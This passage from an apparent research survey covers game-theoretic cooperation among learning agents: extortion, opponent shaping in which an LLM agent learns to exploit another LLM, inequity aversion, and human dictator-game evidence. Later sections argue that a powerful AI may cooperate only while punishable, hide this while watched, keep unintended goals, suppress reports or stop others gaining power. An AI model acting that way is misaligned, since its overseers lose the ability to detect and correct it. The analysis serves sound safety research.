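In the third column, cooperation in the last round counts as 1 and defection as 0. Each change in that column is 1/26 of the number beside it in the last column. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because a player can't start cooperating more often than it stops. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the co-player's whatever the co-player does.

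A co-player that always cooperates against this strategy averages about 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner about 3.73. A selfish learner gives in because 1.91 is better than 1. The two players' gains stay in fixed proportion, so the learner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's faster. Press and Dyson compare a co-player that understands this to the responder in an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

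Tit-for-tat can't lose much to an extortioner. It enforces equal average payoffs, while the extortioner enforces a three-to-one split of any gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Both conditions hold only when each player earns 1. They end up in mutual defection, so tit-for-tat avoids exploitation but loses the benefits of cooperation.

An inequity-averse agent's response depends on envy. If its long-run average is y, the extortioner is ahead by 2(y − 1), and applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to these averages gives the agent a utility of

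y − 2α(y − 1) = 1 + (1 − 2α)(y − 1)

When the envy weight α is above 1/2, any cooperation with the extortioner lowers this utility, so the agent does best to settle for mutual defection. When α is below 1/2, the agent gives in to the extortion. Guilt makes no difference, because the agent never earns more than the extortioner. More generally, an agent refuses an extortioner that takes χ times its surplus if α exceeds 1/(χ − 1). An agent therefore needs less envy to refuse a greedier extortioner, while an extortioner that takes only slightly more than its share can still profit from a moderately envious agent.

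### When the extortioner keeps changing

A fixed extortioner can't push its co-player's payoff below 1, the payoff for mutual defection, since the co-player can always defect. An agent that changes its strategy while the co-player is learning can push the payoff lower. M-FOS did this to naive learners, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found that a language model could do it to another language model.

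The experiment used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, both trained by reinforcement learning. Each move was a single letter. The naive learner saw the rules and the last round, and updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It updated only after five episodes, by which time its co-player had already learned from its behaviour several times. ShapeLLM puts SHAPER's memory of earlier episodes into the text prompt because this kind of language model has no internal memory that carries over between episodes.

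In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, two naive learners each earned 1 point per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. During training, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation steady so that the learner kept cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. The same thing happened when the learner started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though the shaper had to encourage the more reluctant cooperators for longer. When an ordinary learner was given a count of past outcomes within each episode, both players still earned 1 point, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

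The shaper also won in Chicken, 2.98 to 1.01. These scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the learner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested only one small model in games with two moves, and the models could not talk to each other.

The researchers then gave the shaper two kinds of concern for its co-player. When its reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, the game's equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperates and the naive learner defects, which left the shaper open to exploitation. In the other version, they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its other payoffs unchanged. Both players then learned to cooperate, and the naive learner earned 2.86. These altered payoffs rank the outcomes as a sufficiently guilty inequity-averse agent would, with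 mutual cooperation at the top and being exploited at the bottom.

### DUOS and its tournament

The exploited agents in these experiments were also selfish, but a shaper could still lead them step by step into a bad position. Lee and colleagues report an especially clear case with DUOS, their learned rule for updating a policy. DUOS played a naive learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds, and both updated their policies between matches. At first, each cooperated about half the time. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. In the last match, DUOS averaged 4.39 points a round, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

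A replay of the games with DUOS's final policy in place from the first match tested whether DUOS had been steering its co-player. In the replay, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds and DUOS averaged 1.37 in the last match. The final policy gives a learner little reason to cooperate, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS had changed its behaviour during the original games.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% at the end, and the result was similar when the copies came from separate training runs. DUOS spent 40% of its initial training in self-play, where Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two returns. This gave DUOS a direct incentive to learn to cooperate with itself, so the cooperation didn't arise from selfishness alone.

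The tournament paired DUOS with reproductions of earlier methods, including POLA and Reciprocator. POLA, from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, is the successor to LOLA. Reciprocator gives an agent extra reward tied to its co-player's returns. These are the results per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with games against copies excluded from the average score.

| Method | Average score | Its reward against the naive learner | The naive learner's reward |
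|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| M-FOS, seeing only the last match | 1.73 | 3.13 | 1.83 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.93 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | – |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 |

DUOS came first although six of its eight co-players outscored it head to head. It still has the highest average excluding games against the naive learner, 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. LOLA exploited the naive learner least, and Reciprocator earned less than the naive learner did. Most pairs of shapers earned less than 2 points each, much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to that for mutual cooperation. For example, M-FOS and SHAPER averaged 1.42 and 1.35 against each other.

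Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments in four other games and rescaled each game's scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. Across all five games, DUOS averaged 0.82, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the naive learner 0.39. DUOS's weakest results were fifth place in Stag Hunt, which it played without retraining, and third in Coins and Chicken. In Coins, its rule had turned into ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping, and SHAPER and M-FOS outscored it.

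Resisting exploitation can lower an agent's own score, as it did in the game of Chicken. Two drivers who both swerve get 3 points each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners and learned to go straight. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, did not give way. The drivers mostly crashed, and DUOS earned 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER.

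A version of DUOS trained on Chicken yielded to M-FOS, earning 0.98 while M-FOS earned nearly 4. In a tournament without SHAPER, this version averaged 2.11 points, compared with 1.81 for the stubborn version, which was harder to exploit. The yielding version still finished third instead of first because yielding also raised its rivals' scores. Which version is better depends on whether the designer cares about the agent's own score or about what other agents learn from bullying it.

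Lee and colleagues tried to make DUOS more robust by training it against opponents built to exploit it. They froze the current rule, trained a new network to earn as much as possible against it, added that network to DUOS's training partners and resumed training. They did this six times. To measure exploitability, they trained another exploiter and compared its earnings with those of a standard reference strategy facing the same rule.

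The extra training worked well in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144, and DUOS went from beating three of its six rivals to beating all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but the margin of error includes no improvement. Training against exploiters may therefore be a useful defence, but there is not yet clear evidence that it works in a social dilemma.

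The ranking warrants some caution because the paper is a preprint and the researchers reproduced or adapted the rival methods themselves. Lee and colleagues left out Advantage Alignment and LOQA, a related method, because both failed the reproduction tests. They kept SHAPER, although it fell slightly short of its target in the Prisoner's Dilemma. COALA-PG has no released code, and the reconstruction could not reproduce the mixed-group training that had taught the original to cooperate with other shapers. Its last place is therefore weak evidence about the original method. The tournament did not include amTFT or any inequity-averse agent.

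### Whether a fixed preference survives among selfish rivals

If people copy whichever agents earn the most, a preference that leaves agents earning less than their selfish co-players may die out even when it benefits the group. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way of studying this, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how fast each preference spreads. A player prone to guilt may feel better after cooperating, but that feeling doesn't help guilt spread because it isn't part of the material payoff.

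The outcome depends heavily on whether players can see one another's preferences. Suppose a share x of a large population has guilt with β = 0.6 and no envy, the rest are selfish, and random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If preferences are visible, guilty players can cooperate with each other and defect against selfish ones. They then average 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, while selfish players average 1, so guilt spreads even when x starts small.

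If preferences are hidden and a share x of players are guilty and cooperate with everyone, guilty players average 3x and selfish players average 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Selfish players always do better, so the share of guilty players falls. Once it drops below half, guilty players no longer trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone defects and earns 1. Some guilt can survive after that because it no longer lowers a player's payoff.

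Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya prove general versions of these results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When players can see one another's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. Otherwise, newcomers could recognise one another and play a better outcome among themselves, while treating everyone else as the existing population does, and so do better than that population. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in a single Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

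Making its preferences visible doesn't protect an agent that cooperates with everyone. If players with a plain weight w above 2/3 replace the guilty players, selfish players defect against them whether or not they can see w. The average payoffs are again 3x for the cooperators and 1 + 4x for the selfish players, but now the cooperators' share keeps falling below one half because they never stop cooperating. A preference can survive only if it makes the agent behave differently towards selfish players.

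Recognition need not be perfect. Suppose each guilty player independently recognises another guilty player half the time, and cooperates only then. Two of them average 2.25 points each, well above the 1 that selfish players earn. But the sign they use to recognise each other must be hard to fake, because a selfish player would earn 5 whenever a guilty player mistook it for another guilty player.

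The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues can see each other's recent rewards but not each other's α and β. They would have to infer a stranger's preferences from its behaviour, which takes several rounds, and a selfish player could cooperate for show in the meantime. They would then have to get some of the protection that visible preferences give in theory by withdrawing cooperation later, as a reciprocator does.

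### A tournament that would settle the comparison

None of these experiments tests retaliating and inequity-averse agents against the same selfish co-players. A fair tournament would include amTFT, both versions of RQA, a shaper trained in a mixed group, and inequity-averse agents with guilt alone, envy alone and both. All should have the same memory and, as far as possible, the same network and training budget. Some methods need to see the co-player's rewards, so the organisers should run the games both with and without that information.

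Each entrant would need to face at least four co-players: a constant defector, a selfish learner starting from scratch, a shaper, and a new exploiter trained specifically against that entrant. The exploiter is the hardest test because it can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated, although its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Each entrant would also need to face copies of itself and other cooperative agents, because an agent can avoid exploitation by defecting against everyone.

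The organisers should report both players' rewards in every pairing. The most useful measure of exploitation would be how much more the best exploiter earns against an agent than a cooperator does. A second measure should compare the agent's earnings with what it would get from mutual defection. Inequity-averse agents should play once with their policies frozen and once while still learning, to show whether they are exploited because of their preference or because their trained policy doesn't adapt.

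An agent could earn a high average score without cooperating well. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest built on Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. The organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 unseen scenarios with ready-made co-players. The top entries tended to do well where the scenario didn't call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used a policy hard-coded for particular games.

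Tests in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins would show whether envy protects an agent as well as explicit retaliation when there are only two players. Tests in Cleanup and Harvest would show whether that protection lasts in a group, where withdrawing cooperation also hurts the players who cooperated. If an agent with both guilt and envy matched amTFT at resisting a co-player built to exploit it and at cooperating with copies of itself, reciprocity would lose the main advantage it has over fixed preferences when co-players are selfish.

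## When one agent cannot be retaliated against

Retaliation deters a selfish co-player only if it makes that co-player worse off. An agent that cannot punish its co-player therefore has no way to deter it. When the agent itself cannot be punished, any reason it has to cooperate must come from its own preferences or from somebody outside the game.

### A co-player beyond punishment

Suppose a defection gains the co-player 2 points, and the agent responds by withdrawing its cooperation for good, which costs the co-player p points in every later round. The losses begin one round after the gain, so together they are worth pδ/(1 − δ) when the co-player makes its choice. The threat deters it only if

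pδ/(1 − δ) > 2

which is the same as δ > 2/(2 + p).

| Cost of punishment per round (p) | δ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0 | No δ is high enough |

The top row is grim trigger in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where punishment replaces 3 points a round with 1. A much smaller punishment can still deter a very patient co-player, but it has to last longer. At δ = 0.99, two rounds are enough if p is 2, but the agent needs 23 rounds if p is 0.1. If the agent also loses 2 points in each of those 23 rounds by giving up mutual cooperation, it loses 46 points to punish a defection that took 3 from it.

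Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem for amTFT requires the same condition. If the co-player can gain at most 2 from a single move and loses p per round under mutual defection, the requirement becomes p/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, the inequality above. It must hold in every state of the game, so a co-player that is safe from punishment only in certain positions can still defect profitably there.

When the condition fails, amTFT cannot find a punishment long enough to outweigh the co-player's gain, so its designers must choose a fallback. If it goes on cooperating, the co-player exploits it every time. If it defects for good, it earns 1 point a round instead of 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the co-player still has no reason to change its behaviour. Reciprocity can therefore limit an agent's losses even when it no longer deters the co-player, provided the agent is free to withdraw.

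Opponent shaping fails for a related reason. One factor in LOLA's shaping term is the cross-derivative ∇₁∇₂V², the agent's influence on what the co-player gains by changing its policy. If the co-player's return V² does not depend on the agent's policy, this factor is zero, so the shaping term vanishes and LOLA becomes a naive learner. In the simplified game used earlier to explain LOLA, the agent's cooperation was worth 2 points to the co-player. If it is worth b points instead, the shaping term pushes the agent towards returning cooperation at a rate of 2bη₂, where η₂ is the co-player's learning rate, while the naive term pushes the other way at 0.5. The shaping term is therefore stronger only if η₂ exceeds 1/(4b), which is 1/8 when b is 2 and 2.5 when b is 0.1. The co-player also stops responding once b is below 1, because cooperating loses it 1 point and even a perfect tit-for-tat player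 returns only b.

Shaping also requires the agent's harm to depend on what the co-player does. If the agent can hurt the co-player, but only by the same amount whatever the co-player does, V² depends on the agent's policy but the cross-derivative is still zero. The co-player loses points but does not learn to defect less as a result.

Methods that observe a co-player's learning instead of predicting it, such as M-FOS and COALA-PG, can do no better here. If a co-player learns only from its own reward, and the agent can't affect that reward, the co-player will on average learn the same things whatever the agent does. Cooperation then depends on whether the co-player cares about the agent's reward.

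### An agent with nothing to fear

Now suppose the agent is the one that cannot be punished. Whatever the co-player does, the agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The co-player gets 3 points if the agent cooperates and 0 if the agent defects. Even if the co-player reciprocates perfectly, its retaliation doesn't change the agent's payoff, so a selfish agent does best by defecting in every round, however patient it is.

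Making the agent a shaper would not help. The other factor in LOLA's shaping term, ∇₂V¹, measures how changes in the co-player's policy affect the agent's return. It is zero when the co-player can't affect the agent, so the agent gains nothing by shaping the co-player's policy. LOLA's shaping works only when each player can affect the other's reward.

An agent with guilt cooperates if β is above 0.4. This is the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperator, but in that game the agent also had to trust its co-player. A powerless co-player can't exploit the agent, so the agent doesn't need that trust. This removes the main weakness of guilt in the case where reciprocity stops working.

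How much guilt an agent needs depends on the game. Suppose it can divide ten units between itself and a co-player who has no say. If it keeps x units, and x is at least 5, its Fehr–Schmidt utility is

x − β(x − (10 − x)) = 10β + (1 − 2β)x

Utility rises with x if β is below 0.5, so the agent keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, utility falls as x rises, so the agent keeps exactly half. It never gives away more than half, because it would lose units and might also feel envy. If β is exactly 0.5, the agent is indifferent between all divisions from an even split to keeping everything.

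An agent with β = 0.45 would therefore cooperate with a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma but keep all ten units here. In general, a guilty agent that is ahead will make a sacrifice if β exceeds the amount it gives up divided by the amount by which the gap narrows. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up 2 points and closes a gap of 5, so the threshold is 0.4. Giving away one unit narrows the gap by only 2, so the threshold here is 0.5. It would fall to 1/3 if each unit doubled in value on its way to the co-player, and rise to 2/3 if each unit lost half its value.

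An agent that simply values others' payoffs can do worse on this test. If it adds w times the co-player's payoff to its own, it keeps all ten units when w is below 1 and gives them all away when w is above 1. With w between 2/3 and 1, it cooperates unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma but gives a powerless co-player nothing, because giving units away doesn't increase the total. Designers who want a powerful agent to share have to make it care about how rewards are distributed or value others' rewards more than its own.

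The Fehr–Schmidt agent jumps from keeping everything to an even split because its utility function is piecewise linear. Hughes and colleagues note that most people in such experiments offer between 10% and 50%. Wei and colleagues' preference, which combines altruism and fairness, can produce divisions in between. With a selfishness weight s of 0.7 and ρ close to 0, an agent with this preference keeps 7 units and gives away 3.

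### Three games with a button

Hughes and colleagues tested selfish, guilty and envious agents in Dictate apples and two similar games. In all three, the players are in separate rooms and only one player has a button.

| Game | Player with the button | Effect of the button | Apples it costs that player | Agents that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | The one with all the apples | Sends its uneaten apples to the other room | All it has not yet eaten | Guilty |
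| Give apples | The one with twice as many apples | Adds apples to the other room | None | Guilty |
| Take apples | The one with half as many apples | Removes all the uneaten apples from the other room | None | Envious |

Selfish agents never pressed the button in any of the three games. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples.

Dictate apples is a harder test of guilt than Give apples because guilt has to outweigh the loss of the apples the agent sends away. In Give apples, an agent can narrow its lead without losing any apples, so even a very small β gives it a reason to press.

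An example with apples shows the harm that envy can do. If the envious agent has 10 apples and the other player has 20, the agent's utility is 10 − 10α when both eat everything. If the agent destroys the other player's apples before they are eaten, its utility rises to 10. The agent gains no apples, and the other player loses 20 because it started with more. The destruction also can't teach the richer player anything, because that player had no opportunity to behave better.

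Among players who can exploit one another, envy helps protect an agent by making it withdraw cooperation from a defector. But if the agent is beyond retaliation and is behind, envy gives it a reason to harm a defenceless player who has done nothing wrong. Designers could give such an agent only guilt, which would be safer, but it would then lack envy's protection if it later met an exploiter.

These results confirm that the penalties produce the expected behaviour in games where agents trained with them. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether an agent that learned to share with one powerless player would share with another in a new setting. They also did not compare guilt with amTFT or any shaping method in these games.

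The way those agents work suggests that a shaper maximising its own reward would leave the button alone, as the selfish agents did. But amTFT's cooperative policy is trained to maximise both players' total reward, so it would press the button in Give apples, where pressing creates more apples, and leave it alone in Take apples, where pressing destroys them. In Dictate apples it would have no reason to press, because the total stays the same whoever eats the apples.

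amTFT would thus treat a powerless player well in some cases, but only because its designers gave the cooperative policy a prosocial goal. The retaliation rule would never come into play, since the other player has no way to defect. If the designers used an inequity-averse goal instead, which Lerer and Peysakhovich say the method allows, amTFT could learn to share in Dictate apples too.

### The argument from power

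The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to make humans feel their resentment. He concludes that "the laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could own no property. In his account, justice exists because it is useful to people who can help and harm each other. It would be useless between humans and these creatures, and only human compassion and kindness would protect them.

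What Hume calls justice resembles reciprocity, and what he calls humanity resembles a fixed prosocial preference. He thought a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from the protection of law, should arm himself and look to his own survival. He also thought that people who cared about everyone else as much as themselves would never have needed rules of property or promises.

But one of Hume's own examples shows how unreliable compassion can be. He writes that Europeans, whom he considered greatly superior to the native peoples of the Americas, were tempted to see themselves as standing above those peoples as humans stand above animals. They then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Compassion was supposed to restrain them once justice no longer did, but they stopped acting on it.

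David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from self-interest alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier sees moral rules as terms that rational people would accept because they all gain from cooperating. Each person becomes disposed to keep the rules with others who are disposed to do the same. Gauthier assumes that the parties don't care about one another, so that his argument will work even for people who don't.

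That assumption limits whom the rules protect. Each party must benefit from including the others, so the rules cover only those who can contribute something or at least threaten to disrupt cooperation. Critics object that this may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Gauthier does rule out bargaining from a position gained by making others worse off, but his reason is that people would not otherwise keep to the agreement. If the weaker party's compliance makes no difference, a selfish stronger party loses nothing by ignoring the rule.

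One response is to let the parties care about each other from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Susan Dimock's objection that others may then exploit people who care, and that this is a particular danger for women, whom many cultures train to put others first. Her objection is strongest when both sides have power, and has less force when the party who cares cannot be retaliated against, since the weaker party can do little to exploit that care.

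Another response is to base justice on respect for persons instead of mutual advantage, as John Rawls appears to do. But Stark notes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that even Rawls endorses Hume's idea that justice applies only between people of equal ability. A theory can therefore start from respect for everyone and still rely on a rough balance of power.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, make a similar argument about AI systems far more capable than people. Greater intelligence might lead a system to treat people well because it finds good behaviour useful for its other goals, acquires a lasting benevolent disposition, or comes to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is likely to be enough unless designers deliberately bring it about. In a talk summarised in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon,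 2010), Fox explained that the first kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the system, and people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence.

The bounded-punishment calculation shows why such a change could be hard to predict. A selfish agent with δ = 0.99 cooperates as long as others can reduce its payoff by more than about 0.02 points a round. If its power grows gradually, it may behave like an agent with strong guilt until punishment falls below that level, and then start defecting. Its designers could not tell which kind of agent they had by observing it while it was still vulnerable. If both sides could predict when punishment would become too weak, cooperation might break down earlier, for the same reason that it unravels in a game with a known last round.

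This argument shows that an agent that cooperates only from fear of retaliation loses its reason to cooperate once it becomes too powerful for its co-players to retaliate against. It does not show that a fixed prosocial preference would be safe, or that training would produce one. Its strength depends on whether anything else would restrain the agent and whether a prosocial preference would last.

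### Witnesses and reputation

A victim who can't retaliate may still be able to tell others. In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, so an agent that mistreats one person can lose the help of everyone else.

Suppose that each defection has a probability x of becoming known, and that exposure then costs the agent p points a round, after subtracting anything it still gains by mistreating the victim. The threat deters defection if

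xpδ/(1 − δ) > 2

With p = 2, a one-in-ten chance of exposure has the same effect as a certain punishment of 0.2 points a round, so the agent's δ must be above 0.91 instead of 0.5.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) shows that a selfish learner can respond to this kind of incentive. At each step of the game, a donor meets a recipient and chooses how much to give, and the recipient gains more than the donor gives up. The recipient then adds a signal between 0 and 1 to the donor's public record. Future donors can consider that record when the former donor is a recipient.

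Learning to act well in this game is difficult because a gift benefits the donor indirectly. The gift affects the recipient's signal, which influences how later partners behave, and this may change other people's reputations before any reward returns to the donor. Lin and colleagues' agent fits models of the other players to their public behaviour, then uses them to calculate how a small change in its own gifts or signals would affect its later rewards through every such chain of effects. The agent maximises only its own reward and receives no bonus for helping.

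In the main experiment, the learner faced one player who cooperated more when both players had good reputations and another who always defected. The learner earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have produced. How much it gave and the signals it sent both depended on the recipient's reputation. Two other learning methods, including one that adjusted rewards for reputation, learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

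When each pair met only once, the learner earned 79% of the full-cooperation payoff. It still adjusted its gifts to the recipient's reputation, but it now sent the same signal about everyone. Reputation therefore replaced much of the incentive that repeated meetings had provided, though the learner no longer had enough reason to report accurately on others, which is a problem for a system that relies on honest reports.

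The result supports the reply only under favourable conditions. The other players followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows that a selfish agent can adapt to an existing reputation system. It did not test whether selfish agents would create or maintain one. The learner also had no reason to help a recipient whose opinion would not affect its later rewards. In a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it exploited partners in good standing to collect the temptation payoff of 5, even though those partners used a well-known rule for judging reputations.

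A powerless party also needs a way to report what happened, and third parties must believe the report, act on it and have something the agent wants. Animals can't report what happened to them, and an agent that controls communication channels may be able to suppress reports from others. Reputation can restrain an agent that is stronger than its victim but weaker than the rest of the community. But an agent that no longer needs anyone's help has no reason to care about its reputation, because p is zero for every witness as well.

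Economists who study stateless societies describe other reasons for the strong to spare the weak. For example, the weak may be able to move to a rival's territory, or the strong may expect to keep taking a share of what the weak produce. In both cases, the weak can still withhold something, so they are not completely powerless.

### Power that may not last

An agent that cannot be punished today may be punishable later. If others will remember how it treated them, even a selfish agent has some reason to behave well now.

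Here x is instead the chance in each round that the balance of power shifts, after which an agent that has defected permanently loses p points a round. Deterrence still requires xpδ/(1 − δ) > 2. With p = 2 and a 1% chance of a shift each round, δ must be above 0.99. The risk of a shift can therefore deter a very patient agent, but an agent that gives less weight to the future will defect for the certain gain.

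An agent may also be able to change x. Instead of treating the weak well in case they become strong, it can make sure they never do. This removes the threat and lets the agent keep defecting, so a selfish agent will prefer this option if it takes few enough resources. Fear of losing power can then make the agent treat others worse, particularly if it believes its earlier behaviour has already given them a reason to retaliate.

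A broader version of the reply is that a powerful agent might spare weaker ones in the hope that any stronger agent that arrives later will spare it. This would influence a selfish agent only if the stronger one were likely to find out how it had treated weaker agents and to treat it accordingly. The argument therefore depends on a third party with the power to punish, as the appeal to reputation does.

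### Whether a trained preference lasts

A fixed preference avoids these difficulties only if it remains fixed. One reason to expect it to remain so is that an agent that changed its final goals would be less likely to achieve its present ones. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, predicts that a superintelligent system would usually keep final goals that are bad for humanity, even if it could make moral judgements well. The same incentive would help to preserve good goals, but also any goals that training produced and the designers did not intend.

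Training with a guilt penalty may not give an agent a lasting concern for others. The agent may learn habits that reduced the penalty during training, such as pressing a particular button, without learning to look for powerless players elsewhere. If its designers later remove the penalty and continue training on the agent's own reward, that reward will not preserve the habit in Dictate apples, because the agent loses apples with each press. If the co-player could retaliate, the loss of cooperation might reveal the change and give the agent a reason to reverse it.

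Competition can also remove a prosocial preference. In the earlier model of hidden and visible preferences, guilt could spread when it was visible because players who felt guilt could find one another and cooperate. Visibility doesn't help in this way when the powerless player has nothing to offer in return. An agent that shares ten units equally keeps five, while a selfish rival keeps all ten, and the powerless player can't reward the first or punish the second. If people copy the agents that earn most, the selfish kind will spread unless some third party prefers to deal with agents that share.

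## How people and language models treat those who cannot retaliate

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the receiver can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the receiver cannot refuse. The games are otherwise the same, so economists compare them to find out how much of people's generosity depends on the receiver's power to refuse.

### Taking away the power to refuse

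Ultimatum offers alone can't show whether a proposer cares about the receiver. Suppose the two are dividing ten units and the receiver is inequity-averse, with an envy weight of α. Refusing gives the receiver a utility of 0, while accepting an offer of s units, where s is less than 5, gives s − α(10 − 2s). The receiver therefore does better by refusing any offer below 10α/(1 + 2α), which is 2.5 units when α is 0.5 and 3.3 when α is 1. A selfish proposer who expects the receiver's α to be 1 will offer about a third of the money.

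In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the ultimatum game, where the receiver can refuse an offer, with the dictator game, where the receiver can't. They ran both games with and without real money. When players were paid, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, whether the sum was $5 or $10. The researchers concluded that fairness by itself can't explain what proposers do, because proposers who cared only about fairness would divide the money the same way in both games. The ultimatum results were replicable only when players were paid.

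In a later review of 37 ultimatum studies, proposers offered 40% on average, and receivers rejected about 16% of offers. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined more than a hundred dictator experiments and found that people gave away less, 28.3% on average. About 36% gave nothing, so those who gave something gave about 44% on average.

The difference of about 12 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much fear of rejection raises offers, because the two averages come from different experiments. Even a small risk of rejection could produce this difference. If the offer is accepted, a selfish proposer keeps 60% after offering 40%, and 72% after offering 28%. The higher offer therefore earns more on average if the lower one is less than five-sixths as likely to be accepted.

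The 28% that remains can't come from fear of the receiver. It looks like the fixed preference that guilty agents showed in Dictate apples, though several later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation.

### Why a gift may not show a fixed preference

Dictators give much less when the experimenter changes details that shouldn't matter to somebody who cares only about the final division. Hoffman and colleagues found substantially less giving when a double-blind procedure hid each dictator's choice even from the experimenters. Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions, and giving almost disappeared. Someone who wants the other person to have money has no reason to pay to avoid the chance to give it, yet when Lazear and colleagues let people avoid the game for a small fee, the share who gave something fell from 61% to 23%.

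List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested nearly 200 dictators and let some of them take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer people gave anything when they could also take. A fixed preference over payoffs can't easily explain this. A dictator who would rather give $2 than nothing should still prefer giving $2 when they can also take $1, because the new option doesn't change either of those outcomes. They might switch to taking, but they shouldn't switch to giving nothing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula they shouldn't switch to taking either, because a dictator who gives money away to reduce their lead has no wish to increase it.

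The result makes more sense if people judge an action against the alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the standard game, but it looks restrained when the dictator could have taken the other player's money. A later experiment varied how much dictators had to take to reach the same set of possible final payoffs. Receivers tended to end up with more when a given division required more taking, which suggests that people dislike the act of taking as well as its result.

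The estimated effect of an option to take on giving depends partly on how researchers code the experiments. Engel reported no statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated the analysis and confirmed the other results, but found that the option significantly reduced giving. Even so, many of List's dictators stopped short of the most selfish choice available.

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators in a dictator game choose between two options. In some versions, the dictators could leave it uncertain how their choice affected the other person's payoff, and they behaved significantly less generously in those versions. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment in which people could ignore the consequences of their choice by clicking a button.

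An example shows why this is a problem for inequity aversion. Suppose option A pays the dictator 6 and option B pays 5. The receiver gets either 1 from A and 5 from B, or 5 from A and 1 from B, with equal chances, and the dictator can find out which for free. If the dictator knows that A leaves the receiver with 1, A is worth 6 − 5β and B is worth 5, so anyone with a guilt weight β above 0.2 chooses B. If A instead gives the receiver 5, everyone chooses A. For a dictator with β between 0.2 and 1, the two policies have these expected utilities:

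| Dictator's policy | Expected utility | With β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Find out, then choose | 5.5 − 0.5β | 5.2 |
| Stay ignorant and choose A | 6 − 3β | 4.2 |

Finding out the receiver's payoff gives higher utility whenever β is above 0.2. Anyone who would give up money to help a receiver whose payoff they knew should therefore want to know it. A person who prefers not to know isn't maximising this utility.

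One explanation is that people give because they don't want to look selfish, to themselves or to others. *Face saving or fair minded* (2013) quotes Dana, Cain and Dawes, who suggest that knowing the receiver will think badly of an anonymous dictator can be enough to make the dictator give, even though the receiver can't retaliate. If that is the motive, some of the giving in these games may stop when the receiver wouldn't find out what happened.

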